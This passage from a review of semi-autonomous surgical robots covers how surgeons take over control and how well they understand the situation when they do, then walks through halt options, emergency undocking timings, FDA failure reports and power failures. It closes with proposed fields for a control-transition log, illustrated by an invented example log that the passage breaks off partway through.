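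The example takeover took 5.0 seconds from the start of the problem. That is fast enough for the slower bleed, but at the faster rate, blood would hide the artery by the time the surgeon tried to grip it. It is also too slow for either drifting tool. In those cases, the software should halt the robot as soon as it detects the drift, before requesting a takeover. For the tool 5 mm from a vessel, a detector that took a second to react would be too slow, so the robot needs to move more slowly there or have a boundary it cannot cross.

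All these estimates assume that the robot still works. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, describes failures that the team cannot fix during the operation, such as a lost connection between the console and the arms. The surgeon may then have to convert to conventional surgery, and the team must remove the robot and reach the bleeding vessel in the time available.

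## What does the surgeon know when control comes back?

A surgeon who reaches the controls in time can still do harm by misreading the situation. Nobody appears to have measured surgeons' situational awareness as they took over from a robot during an operation. The nearest evidence comes from students doing computer tasks, drivers taking over a simulated car, and surgical teams using robots that don't move on their own. It suggests a surgeon who has only been watching will know less about what is happening than one who has been operating.

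### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Suppose a robot is peeling the gallbladder off the liver when it halts and requests a takeover because blood has appeared near the clipped cystic artery. The surgeon needs all three parts of situational awareness for both the robot and the patient.

| Part | The patient | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Blood is collecting beside the artery | It has halted with the left grasper closed |
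| Understanding | A clip has slipped | The grasper is holding the gallbladder clear of the artery |
| Foreseeing | Blood will soon hide the artery | Opening the grasper will drop the gallbladder across the view |

Each part can fail separately. A surgeon might see the blood but assume it is oozing from the surface of the liver, which is common and usually harmless. Another might realise that the clip has slipped but open the grasper to free an instrument and lose sight of the artery.

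The right-hand column shows where semi-autonomous surgery adds most to the surgeon's work. In teleoperation, surgeons know what each instrument is holding because they closed its jaws themselves, but after the robot has worked alone, they have to find out what it is holding.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers measure situational awareness in three main ways, which Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*.

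In the freeze method, researchers stop a simulation partway through and question the surgeon. In a surgical version, they might blank the screen and ask how many clips are on the artery, why the robot has slowed down and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's data. This tests awareness directly and depends little on later memory, but it only works in simulation, because a real patient could keep bleeding during the pause. Surgeons may also learn what to look for from repeated questions.

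Self-rating is simpler, and surgeons could do it after a real operation, but people don't know what they have missed. A surgeon who never noticed a loose clip has no reason to give a low score. Self-rating is still useful alongside the freeze method because together they can identify surgeons who are confident but wrong, who are more dangerous than those who are unsure.

The third method is to infer awareness from performance, such as reaction time or the number of errors. Levendovics and colleagues caution that people can respond well without an accurate picture of the situation. For example, a surgeon who stopped the robot at every unexpected sound would catch many failures without understanding them.

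### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch a machine do a task are often slower to deal with its failure than people who were doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes recommendations or decisions in a specialist field. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and slower decisions were associated with low situational awareness. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

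The slipping-clip example allowed the surgeon 0.8 seconds to decide what to do. That may be realistic for someone who has followed every step, but it is probably too short for a supervisor who first has to work out what the robot was doing.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They created the levels by assigning four functions, such as generating options, to the person, the computer or both. The 0-to-5 scale for surgical robots is based on the same four functions.

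Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times to ask questions.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer carried it out, either with them or alone. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that having the computer carry out the actions helped only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying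 out the actions themselves.

This result is a concern for semi-autonomous surgery, where the surgeon typically approves a plan and the robot executes it. The arrangement that works best in routine operation may leave the surgeon poorly prepared when something goes wrong. However, the participants were students clearing boxes from a screen, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect would be in surgeons with years of manual practice.

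### Why watching is worse than doing

Kaber and Endsley describe several causes, which probably act over different lengths of time.

The first is passive monitoring. A surgeon who is operating has to keep predicting how the tissue will behave in order to choose the next movement. A surgeon who is supervising can watch the same picture without making those predictions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness in their experiment. The same shift could affect a surgeon within seconds of handing over control.

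People get worse at noticing rare events during prolonged monitoring, so lapses in vigilance matter more for a robot that mills bone for many minutes than for the robot that worked on rabbits' appendixes for about half a minute at a time.

Overreliance develops as the robot keeps working without failure. After a hundred uneventful operations, a surgeon may reasonably check it less often, and then notice a failure late or miss it. Kaber and Endsley note that this complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation.

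Skills fade too, probably over months or years. A surgeon who has stopped placing clips by hand may recognise a slipping clip immediately but be clumsy at replacing it.

Automation can also hide a developing problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine was gradually failing. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the crew didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer cope. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A surgical robot could similarly pull harder and harder on stuck tissue while its instruments appeared to be where they should be. Showing the surgeon how hard the robot is pulling would reveal the problem earlier.

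### Taking over a simulated car through a da Vinci console

Levendovics and colleagues used a da Vinci console to study takeovers in driving rather than surgery. They attached parts of a 3D-printed steering wheel to the hand controls and adapted two pedals as the accelerator and brake. The console suited the experiment because drivers could see the road only with their head in the viewer, and a sensor detected when it was there.

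Fifteen licensed drivers, mostly aged 21 to 34, each practised for one minute and then completed four scenarios. In each scenario, the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver looked away from the viewer and typed a message on a phone. An alarm then sounded, and the driver had to take control.

The alarm came three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In two of the four scenarios, the pedestrian had stepped into the road. In the other two, the pedestrian was on the pavement and the alarm was false. One scenario of each kind also had an oncoming car. Participants knew that unnecessary braking would bring a penalty, so braking at every alarm was not a good strategy.

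After each scenario, the participants rated their own reaction and answered questions about what had caused the emergency and what was around them. The researchers gave a point for each correct answer and took one away for each wrong one.

| Average | Runs without a collision | Runs with a collision | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness score | 3.87 | 2.79 | No (p = 0.078) |
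| Takeover time | 2.70 s | 2.82 s | No |
| Satisfaction, from participants' own ratings | 3.35 | 1.93 | Yes |

Most collisions were with the kerb. Takeover times were almost the same with and without a collision, so starting quickly did not seem to separate good takeovers from bad ones. At an unchanged speed, the car would have reached the pedestrian only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the average driver's first input.

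In the third and fourth scenarios, drivers with higher awareness scores had fewer collisions (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55). Awareness scores rose by an average of 0.27 points per scenario, while takeover times stayed about the same. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation plays a decisive role, and that perceiving it may not be enough on its own.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. Across all the runs, the link between awareness and collisions was not statistically significant. When the researchers tested each scenario separately, the link was significant in the last two, but neither result would pass a standard correction for running four tests. All the scenarios took place at the same spot, so scores may have risen partly because participants had learned the street and the kind of questions to expect.

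The awareness score is also hard to interpret. The questionnaire had three factual questions per scenario, so the stated scoring rule allows a maximum of 3, but the average in runs without a collision was 3.87. The score must have included something else. If that was the participants' rating of their own reaction, the link between the score and collisions would be partly circular, because participants already knew whether they had crashed.

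### What the driving experiment means for surgeons

The experiment shows that researchers can use a surgical console to study takeovers, and it gives some reason to measure understanding as well as speed. In the two false-alarm scenarios, about 73% and 60% of drivers recognised that the automation had caused the emergency. The rest took control without understanding why. A surgeon who made the same mistake might search for bleeding that didn't exist and disturb a clip that was holding.

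The results can't show how often surgeons would make such mistakes. The participants were using a da Vinci console to steer a car rather than to perform surgery. They were also looking at a phone when the alarm sounded, which made them more like a surgeon who has turned away than one who is watching the robot. The experiment had no comparison group that watched the road, so it can't show how much the distraction reduced participants' awareness.

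A surgeon who can stop the robot before taking over has time to regain much of the missing awareness, so the driving result is most relevant when stopping isn't enough, such as when an artery is bleeding.

### When the console surgeon loses track of the room

Surgeons can lose awareness of their surroundings even when they make every movement themselves. In *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, Wong and Crowe (2023) report that surgeons tend to become immersed in the console's picture and shut out the rest of the operating theatre. They can't clearly see the patient, the team or the robot's arms, and the arms sometimes collide as a result. Immersion may be more common among surgeons who are still learning, because they have to concentrate harder.

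The surgeon's distance from the patient could also delay recognition of an emergency. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, says the console is typically 2 to 5 metres from the patient and cautions that the surgeon may be slow to register the anaesthetic team's warnings that the patient is deteriorating.

Surgeons disagree about how serious the problem is. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* (2025) surveyed 152 senior doctors and trainees in 35 countries, and 49 (32%) agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their situational awareness compared with keyhole surgery. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. They may have learned to keep track of the room or stopped noticing what they miss, and self-ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

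The 2024 review *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* cites four studies in which immersion significantly impaired the surgeon's awareness of the surroundings. This left nurses and others at the bedside with more responsibility for the patient's safety.

For *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (2025), Krog, Spanager and colleagues recorded six surgical teams discussing how they had handled a simulated massive bleed. In one team, the console surgeon asked whether everybody agreed that they would soon have to convert to open surgery, and nobody answered. An assistant nurse explained that it was easy to get so absorbed in a task that you forgot to reply. Several teams relied on the assistant surgeon at the bedside to pass information between the console and the anaesthetic team.

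The two anaesthesiologists who took part also distrusted the console surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, because blood can collect outside the camera's view. The image a surgeon relies on at takeover may therefore be clear but incomplete.

Immersion can protect the surgeon from distractions. In semi-autonomous surgery, a supervising surgeon could look up to check on the patient and the team, but would then know less about the instruments. Open consoles, which don't enclose the surgeon's head, make it easier to do both. According to *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2024 systematic review, surgeons' awareness improved when team members anticipated the next move without waiting for an instruction. At a takeover, the assistant could briefly state anything the surgeon can't see, such as falling blood pressure or a robotic arm pressing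 against the patient.

### Can a supervisor who rarely acts cope with an emergency?

As a robot becomes more reliable, the surgeon supervising it gets less practice at taking over. Suppose a surgeon supervises 200 operations a year. If the robot needs a takeover in one operation out of 50, the surgeon takes over four times a year. If it needs one in 1,000, the surgeon takes over about once every five years. The failures that remain will probably be the difficult ones, and the surgeon will have to handle them with little recent practice.

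van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor is less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) apply similar reasoning to medicine in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*. They argue that human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, because the supervisor also has to remain competent, stay aware and recognise that the robot has failed.

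The argument is weaker for a halt than for a takeover. The surgeon still has to notice the problem, but pressing stop takes little manual skill. The argument is also weaker while surgeons still do most of their operating by hand. It will matter more for future surgeons who have trained mainly as supervisors.

A more reliable robot can be safer overall even if surgeons handle each of its failures less well. If one robot failed once in 50 operations and surgeons rescued 95% of the patients affected, there would be an average of 1 failed rescue per 1,000 operations. If another failed once in 1,000 operations and surgeons rescued only 50%, the average would be 0.5. These rates are invented, but they show that a good rescue rate is not enough to make a robot safe.

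Designers and hospitals can respond by keeping the surgeon involved, making the robot easier to understand, or having surgeons rehearse takeovers.

#### Leaving part of the task to the surgeon

A surgeon who performs some steps by hand has to follow the operation and keeps some manual skill. Patients may also prefer this arrangement. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), participants expected their surgeon to stay actively involved even when the robot was operating, and wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot was performing each step.

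Manfredi and colleagues recommend deciding task by task how to divide the work between doctor and robot. In a colonoscopy, which examines the large bowel with a flexible camera, a robot might advance the instrument while the doctor interprets the images and decides on treatment. The doctor would supervise throughout and take over manually if the robot's propulsion or tracking failed.

That division keeps the doctor's judgement in use but doesn't preserve the skill of advancing the instrument by hand, which a propulsion failure would require. The same problem would arise in gallbladder surgery if the surgeon always cleared the tissue and the robot always placed the clips. Endsley and Kaber's finding about recovery after failures is consistent with this. It might be better for the surgeon to perform the automated steps by hand in some operations. This would reduce the labour saved, and nobody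 has established how many operations would be needed to maintain the skill.

Manfredi and colleagues based their framework on a review of 60 publications and did not test it in patients. Most research on robotic colonoscopy is still at an early stage. The evidence is stronger for AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, and includes randomised trials showing that doctors find more growths with its help. But the review also cites growing evidence that such software may change where doctors direct their attention, which raises concern about their ability to work without it.

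#### Showing the robot's intent and confidence

A surgeon can check a robot's next movement if the robot displays it with a confidence estimate. The display can also show the reason for the movement and its predicted result.

Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish two meanings of transparency. In teleoperation, it means that the operator can work through the machine as if directly on the patient. In supervision, it means that the operator can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. A console for semi-autonomous surgery has to provide both, and a display that helps during supervision may hinder the surgeon once they are operating by hand.

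The review covered 17 experiments published up to January 2021, just over half of them military and none from surgery. Overall, transparency appeared to improve people's awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload when they responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the information into the main display. Two earlier, smaller reviews also found inconsistent results, so adding information doesn't reliably help.

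In a third group of tasks, people only monitored the machine, and the reviewers' favourable conclusion doesn't cover these. Transparency may therefore work best when the surgeon has a decision to make. Showing the proposed position of a clip and asking the surgeon to accept or move it would be more promising than showing a stream of information to a surgeon who is only watching.

Confidence displays must also be accurate. A surgeon who saw frequent false warnings, like those from the failure predictor in the plastic veins, would learn to ignore them. Manfredi and colleagues warn that poorly designed displays can clutter the screen and tire people with alerts.

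#### Rehearsing takeovers

Simulation lets surgeons practise handling failures they might otherwise meet once in several years. The only direct evidence comes from related emergencies. Krog and colleagues cite a review that found only seven studies of teams rehearsing how to detach a robot from the patient in an emergency. Teams got faster with repeated attempts, and faster teams made fewer errors. In one of the studies, two teams both improved at communication and decision-making, but the team that had also trained in an emergency protocol scored higher.

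A protocol needs practice as well. Less experienced people in Krog's study said a flowchart of everyone's tasks helped them but also slowed them down, because they mentally went through the whole team's tasks before starting their own. Short instructions for each role might avoid this delay.

In the driving experiment, awareness scores rose with repetition, but takeover times did not get shorter. If surgeons respond the same way, a hospital that tracks only their speed could conclude that training has failed even though they understand the situation better.

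Manfredi and colleagues recommend teaching doctors a system's limits, how it fails and when they need to take over. Rehearsals should therefore include different failures at unexpected moments, false alarms, and failures that trigger no alarm. Trainers could pause some rehearsals just after the takeover request and ask the surgeon what each instrument is holding. They should let others run until the surgeon has fixed the problem by hand.

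## What happens after a halt, when the team reviews the case or changes the approach?

After a halt, the surgeon can let the robot resume its plan, give it a new one, finish the step by teleoperation, convert to keyhole or open surgery, or end the operation. Almost all the evidence about these choices comes from teleoperated robots, mostly from simulations and reports of equipment failures.

### Five choices after a halt

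The right choice depends mainly on why the robot stopped and how long the patient can wait. No trial appears to have compared the choices, so the table is based on reasoning.

| Choice | What the surgeon needs to know | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Resume as planned | Whether the cause has gone, and whether tissue or instruments have moved | The bedside assistant, who can see the arms |
| Resume with a new plan | What was wrong with the old plan, and whether the software can carry out the new one | A second surgeon, if the anatomy is in doubt |
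| Finish the step by teleoperation | Whether the camera and hand controls work, and what each instrument is holding | The bedside assistant |
| Convert | Whether anything is controlling the bleeding, and whether the instruments for the new approach are ready | The anaesthetist and the nurses |
| End the operation | Whether the patient is stable, and whether it is safe to leave the step unfinished | The anaesthetist and, if possible, another surgeon |

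Suppose a robot halts while clearing tissue around the cystic duct. If smoke has clouded the camera, the robot can probably resume once the smoke clears. If inflammation has made the duct hard for the software to recognise, waiting won't help, but the surgeon may be able to finish by teleoperation. If the surgeon can't recognise the duct either, taking over won't solve the problem, and the surgeon needs a second opinion or a different approach. Ending the operation is realistic before anyone has cut the duct, but much less so afterwards.

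Teleoperation isn't an option with robots that have no console, such as TSolution One.

Continuing with a faulty robot can be worse than converting to surgery without it. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Poor training in troubleshooting may have contributed as much as the surgeon's decision. A team could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how many minutes to spend on repairs before converting.

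### Pausing to review the case

Wong and Crowe note that pausing to think disrupts the flow of an operation but is also a safety precaution. A pause is only safe if the patient can wait, so the surgeon should first ask the anaesthetist how the patient is doing and check the camera view for bleeding. The surgeon can then tell the team what the robot was doing, why it seems to have stopped and what should happen next. The assistant should repeat the decision aloud before anyone acts.

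A pause also gives the rest of the team a chance to speak. In the simulated bleeds that Krog and colleagues studied, team members were wary of disturbing the console surgeon, even when they needed information. They relied on the surgeon to decide whether to convert, but valued being involved in the decision. Some console surgeons were uncomfortable leading the team, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the console surgeon will organise the review.

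A second surgeon is most useful if they form a view before hearing the first surgeon's. If they are shown the picture and asked "Which structure is the cystic duct?", they might notice a mistake they would miss if asked "This is the cystic duct, isn't it?" They also need to know what the robot has already cut or clipped. They could give an opinion over a video link, but would see only what the camera shows.

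Surgeons already use similar precautions in conventional gallbladder surgery. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons advises them to consider pausing briefly before clipping or cutting a duct, and to get help from another surgeon when conditions are difficult. No trial appears to have tested whether a second opinion prevents injuries after a robot halts.

### What to check before handback

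After a takeover, the software may have an outdated picture of the operation. Before handback, the team should check that:

- they know why the robot halted and have dealt with the cause;
- the software has located the tissue again, and its labels match what the surgeon sees;
- the software has the right tool listed for each arm and the right record of what each tool is holding;
- the plan includes anything the surgeon did by hand, such as placing a clip;
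- the picture is live and has normal depth;
- the stop control works and is within the surgeon's reach.

These checks matter more after a restart. In January 2026, Johnson & Johnson sent hospitals a correction notice for MONARCH, a robot that steers a flexible scope inside the body. According to the FDA, if the software restarted during setup, users had to clear the fault and then restart the whole system, which would make them select the patient side and align the robot again. If a semi-autonomous robot kept the wrong patient side or alignment after a restart, the error could affect all its later movements.

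The lack of an error message doesn't prove that the robot is ready. An FDA recall notice describes outdated software in some da Vinci 5 viewers that could cause one display to fail, removing the surgeon's depth perception, or both to go blank. The robot might give no warning, and the instruments would remain active.

Once the checks are complete, the surgeon can announce the handback and have the assistant repeat it. The robot's first movements should be slow and away from major vessels, so that a mistake shows up while there is still room to stop.

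### Emergency conversion, step by step

To convert in an emergency, the team has to undock the robot, which means detaching its arms from the patient and moving it out of the way. The most detailed guidance comes from Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*. They surveyed 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and surgical assistants, in four rounds. At least 80% of those who voted agreed on each of 37 statements. Where there is time to follow a sequence, the statements suggest roughly these steps:

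1. The surgeon declares an emergency undocking aloud and specifies whether to remove all the arms or only some.
2. The team stops other work and repeats the instruction, including which arm must stay because it is controlling bleeding.
3. The surgeon stops operating, while nurses confirm that the instruments for keyhole and open surgery are available.
4. The surgeon straightens the other instruments and releases them from the tissue. The bedside team removes them, then detaches their arms from the ports, the tubes through which they entered the body.
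5. The remaining arm keeps its grip until a keyhole instrument, or somebody working through an open incision, has controlled the bleeding. If a keyhole instrument takes over, the camera stays in until the team confirms that the bleeding has stopped.
6. The team removes the last arm, and staff wheel the robot away while watching for obstructions.
7. The bedside team confirms that it can reach the patient, and the surgeon scrubs and joins them.

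If nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart stops, the team should remove the instruments as soon as the surgeon explicitly tells them to. Removing them without that instruction could tear tissue that an instrument is still gripping. The anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. A suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon has scrubbed.

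The group took three rounds to agree on what to do with the arm controlling the bleeding. An early version required the team to insert an extra port for a keyhole instrument, but only 66.7% agreed. Several people said that teams usually keep the arm in place until they have opened the patient. The final wording allows either approach, and all 40 people who voted on it agreed.

Ryan and colleagues say that this is expert agreement about what should happen, with no evidence yet that it works. About a third of the participants had never experienced an emergency undocking. Only two were anaesthetists, and none worked mainly as a scrub or circulating nurse, although several statements are instructions for those nurses. The participants also voted on each statement separately, and the researchers themselves decided the order, which matters in an emergency.

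Some steps also depend on how the robot's arms are mounted. If all the arms share one cart, moving it pulls every arm away, so the cart has to stay in place until the last arm is free. If each arm has its own cart, staff can move some carts away while an arm on another keeps hold of the vessel.

Before anyone reaches between the arms of a semi-autonomous robot, the team would also have to stop its program and confirm that it can't resume by itself. The remaining arm must keep its grip after the surgeon leaves the console, which may be impossible if the robot has lost power.

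### How long conversion takes, and what training changes

Researchers have timed these emergencies in simulation. All the studies here used teleoperated robots, so their timings don't include how long a surgeon would need to work out what an autonomous robot had been doing.

In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (2019), Ballas, Cesta and colleagues describe the simulation closest to the slipping-clip emergency. They docked a da Vinci robot to an artificial torso and pumped red fluid through a notched tube. Each of 21 gynaecologists and trainees had to recognise the bleed, direct the undocking and begin open surgery. The participants then received training and repeated the exercise four weeks after their first attempt.

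In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a cardiac arrest. Six teams each did three rounds, and the last round was unannounced and took place three to five months after the others. Half used a da Vinci robot and half used Medtronic's Hugo. Hübler and colleagues also cite earlier resuscitation studies by groups led by Patki and Huser.

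| Study | What the researchers timed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the bleed to starting open surgery | 139 s | 89 s |
| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki's group | Time to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser's group | Time to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |

In Hübler's study, the teams saved time by starting to undock sooner, after 7 seconds instead of 19, and by beginning compressions sooner after undocking. The undocking itself did not get faster, taking about 30 seconds in the first round and 33 in the third. More teams also remembered simple steps such as turning on the lights, which only a third had done in the first round.

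Undocking took 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 with Hugo, but the time to chest compressions did not differ significantly. In five of the nine Hugo runs, the team removed all the instruments and began compressions with one or two arms still attached. Leaving arms attached could work in a cardiac arrest, but it wouldn't give a surgeon the clear access needed to repair an artery.

These results probably make emergencies look easier than they are. In an earlier study of routine operations, the same staff, with no reason to hurry, took 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo. Neither Ballas nor Hübler had a comparison group that repeated the exercise without training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Ballas and colleagues used actors for the rest of the team, which removed much of the confusion real colleagues could cause.

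Even the faster time is long for a bleeding patient. At 4.1 mL/s, the rate in the earlier example of brisk bleeding, a patient would lose about 570 mL in 139 seconds and 365 mL in 89 seconds. Conversion is therefore a poor first response to a bleed if the surgeon can still grip or press on the vessel with a robotic instrument.

*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a team that practised emergency conversion 20 times during simulated prostate operations and cut the time it took by 55.2%. Many of the team's errors occurred because staff had no clear order for their tasks, so the team defined everyone's role and rearranged the operating theatre.

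The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, may need the most help. In Krog's simulations, this nurse had to fetch instruments, help the surgeon into a gown and move the robot at about the same time. The console surgeon could do little until the robot was out of the way. Assigning another person to move the robot might save more time than asking the nurse to work faster.

### Fourteen years of FDA reports

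Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports came from MAUDE, the agency's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. In 1,104 of them (10.4%), the team had to interrupt the procedure to restart the robot, convert to a non-robotic technique or reschedule the operation.

| What the team did | All 10,624 reports | The 536 reports of system errors |
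|---|---|---|
| Restarted the robot | 334 (3.1%) | 231 (43.1%) |
| Converted | 780 (7.3%) | 330 (61.6%) |
| Rescheduled | 270 (2.5%) | 133 (24.8%) |

The rows add up to more than 1,104 because some teams did more than one of these things, such as trying a restart and then converting.

The right-hand column is the closest evidence on what happens after a robot stops itself. In these cases the robot detected a fault it couldn't resolve and entered a safe state. More of them ended in conversion than involved a restart, so a team can't count on being able to resume with the robot. The true share of successful restarts is probably higher than these reports suggest, because a hospital has less reason to report a fault that disappears after two minutes.

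US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the same period, or 63 reported interruptions per 100,000 procedures. This is a minimum, because many problems go unreported. The 780 conversions amount to 0.04% of procedures, whereas studies by individual hospitals found that equipment failures led to conversion in an average of 0.9%, about 20 times that rate. The hospital studies covered different periods and robots, but a gap that large suggests the database misses most conversions.

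Checking the equipment before surgery helps. Of the 1,019 malfunctions that teams found before the procedure began, only 20 led to rescheduling and two to conversion.

In a later, narrower count, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery. Surgeons can often finish a hip replacement with conventional instruments, so a hardware failure during one may be easier to manage than a failure during abdominal surgery.

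### Power failures

A power failure can remove several of the five choices at once. The surgeon may lose the picture and the hand controls together, and a restart may not bring them back.

The *Citizen Petition* (2026), which campaigners sent to the FDA in February, asks the agency to request a recall of the da Vinci 5 because of such failures. It cites a December 2024 letter in which Intuitive told customers that power fluctuations could interrupt the system repeatedly and damage its circuit boards. Intuitive recommended precautions such as unplugging parts of the system daily or adding a backup power supply.

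The campaigners found 50 MAUDE reports from 2025 that listed the da Vinci 5's clearance number, and judged that 17 to 35 of them involved the problem. In one, the power failed during stomach surgery, and the staff tried several restarts and emergency shutdowns before continuing with keyhole instruments. In another, the team tried three times to restart the robot, then finished with a different one. The campaigners also warn in their petition that the pump that keeps the abdomen inflated shares the tower's power supply, so a total power failure could let the abdomen collapse around the instruments.

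These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often. The campaigners selected them to support a recall, and MAUDE reports don't establish the cause of a fault. Some of the failures began with a hospital power cut, which could stop other equipment too.

Johnson & Johnson has had a similar problem. In May 2026, *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots*, an issue of the device engineering newsletter Synaptic Digest, reported that the company had issued a safety notice about unexpected power shutdowns in one of its surgical robots. The newsletter does not name the robot, give a cause or mention any harm to patients. The notice is separate from an August 2024 recall of some MONARCH power cords. The FDA warned that those cords could short-circuit and shut the system down, prolonging the procedure or forcing a conversion.

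In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a survey at a Brazilian university hospital, seven of 25 staff said they had faced an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems. *When seconds matter* recommends planning for such failures before the operation and keeping backup instruments in place.

### When a remote surgeon loses the connection

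Kelly (2026) explains in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that in telesurgery the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient. If the connection fails, the remote surgeon can't take over, convert or even see what is happening, so someone beside the patient has to be able to do all three.

Telesurgery teams have relied on local backup from the start. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg while a surgical team stood by at her bedside. In 2025, the surgeon Vipul Patel operated from Florida on a prostate patient in Angola, also with a team in the operating room there.

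In a safe transfer, the robot would halt as soon as it stopped receiving reliable commands. The local surgeon would then check the patient and take control at a second console. If there were no second console, or the robot had also failed, the local team would undock the robot and continue by keyhole or open surgery.

The software should let only one console command the instruments at a time. Otherwise, if the connection returned while the local surgeon was operating, the remote surgeon's hand movements would suddenly reach the same instruments. Control should return to the remote surgeon only when the local surgeon agrees, after the same checks as any other handback.

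The transfer time depends on where the local surgeon is. A surgeon already seated at a second console might need only a few seconds to match the hand controls to the instruments. One who has to convert to open surgery will probably need minutes, since even trained participants in Ballas's simulation took 89 seconds to start it. If serious bleeding is a risk, the backup should therefore be a surgeon who has followed the procedure from the start and can finish it, rather than only a technician who can restart the robot.

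## What should a record of control transitions contain?

A surgeon who takes over from a robot seconds before a vessel starts bleeding may not remember the exact order of events afterwards. A control log, the time-stamped record of control transitions and the events around them, can help establish that order if the robot stores the right details.

Surgery appears to have no standard for logging control transitions. *Ethics of using data from semi-automated surgical robots*, a 2026 ISMR workshop for clinicians, engineers and ethicists, still treated how robots should record operations as an open question. The most developed models for such a log come from automated cars and companion robots.

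### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time to the millisecond and an entry number | In what order did things happen? |
| Control | Whether the surgeon, the robot or nobody commands each instrument | Whose movement was it? |
| Trigger | The person, sensor or software rule behind the change | Why did control change at that moment? |
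| Surgeon's input | Pedals, buttons, handle movements, grip, and whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer | What did the surgeon do, or try to do? |
| Robot's motion | Commanded and measured position, speed and grip | Did the arm follow its software? |
| Plan and confidence | The next action and the confidence estimate, as the screen showed them | What could the surgeon have expected? |
| Alarms | The wording and sound of each alarm, and any acknowledgement | Did the surgeon have a warning? |
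| Software | The version, and settings such as alarm thresholds | Which rules was the robot following? |
| Video | The matching frame from the camera inside the body | What did the tissue look like? |

The control field needs a separate value for each instrument, because a surgeon may take over the right instrument while the robot keeps holding the gallbladder with the left. If the controller blends the surgeon's commands with the robot's, the log also needs the surgeon's share, α.

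Recording both commanded and measured motion helps to separate two kinds of fault. If the software commanded 2 mm and the arm moved 5 mm, the fault is probably in the motors, the sensors or the load on the arm. If the software commanded 5 mm, the arm moved correctly and the software's decision was wrong.

The robot should store its plan when control changes, since an explanation generated later may not match what the surgeon saw. This would be easy for SRT-H, which already generates its instructions in words.

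### One takeover as a log

In this invented example, a robot is clearing tissue from the cystic artery with a hook that cuts with electric current. The control column refers to the hook. The robot holds the gallbladder with the left grasper throughout.

| No. | Time | Control | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:10.000 | Robot | Step begins: clear tissue beside artery at 2 mm/s. Confidence 0.91. Software 4.2.1 |
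| 2 | 10:42:31.200 | Robot | Warning on screen: smoke in view, confidence 0.58 |
| 3 | 10:42:33.000 | Robot | Takeover request, text and tone: confidence 0.41, threshold 0.50 |
| 4 | 10:42:33.900 | Robot | Surgeon presses acknowledge button |
| 5 | 10:42:34.300 | Robot | Surgeon presses stop pedal |
| 6 | 10:42:34.370 | Nobody | Halt complete: current off, hook moved 0.12 mm after command |
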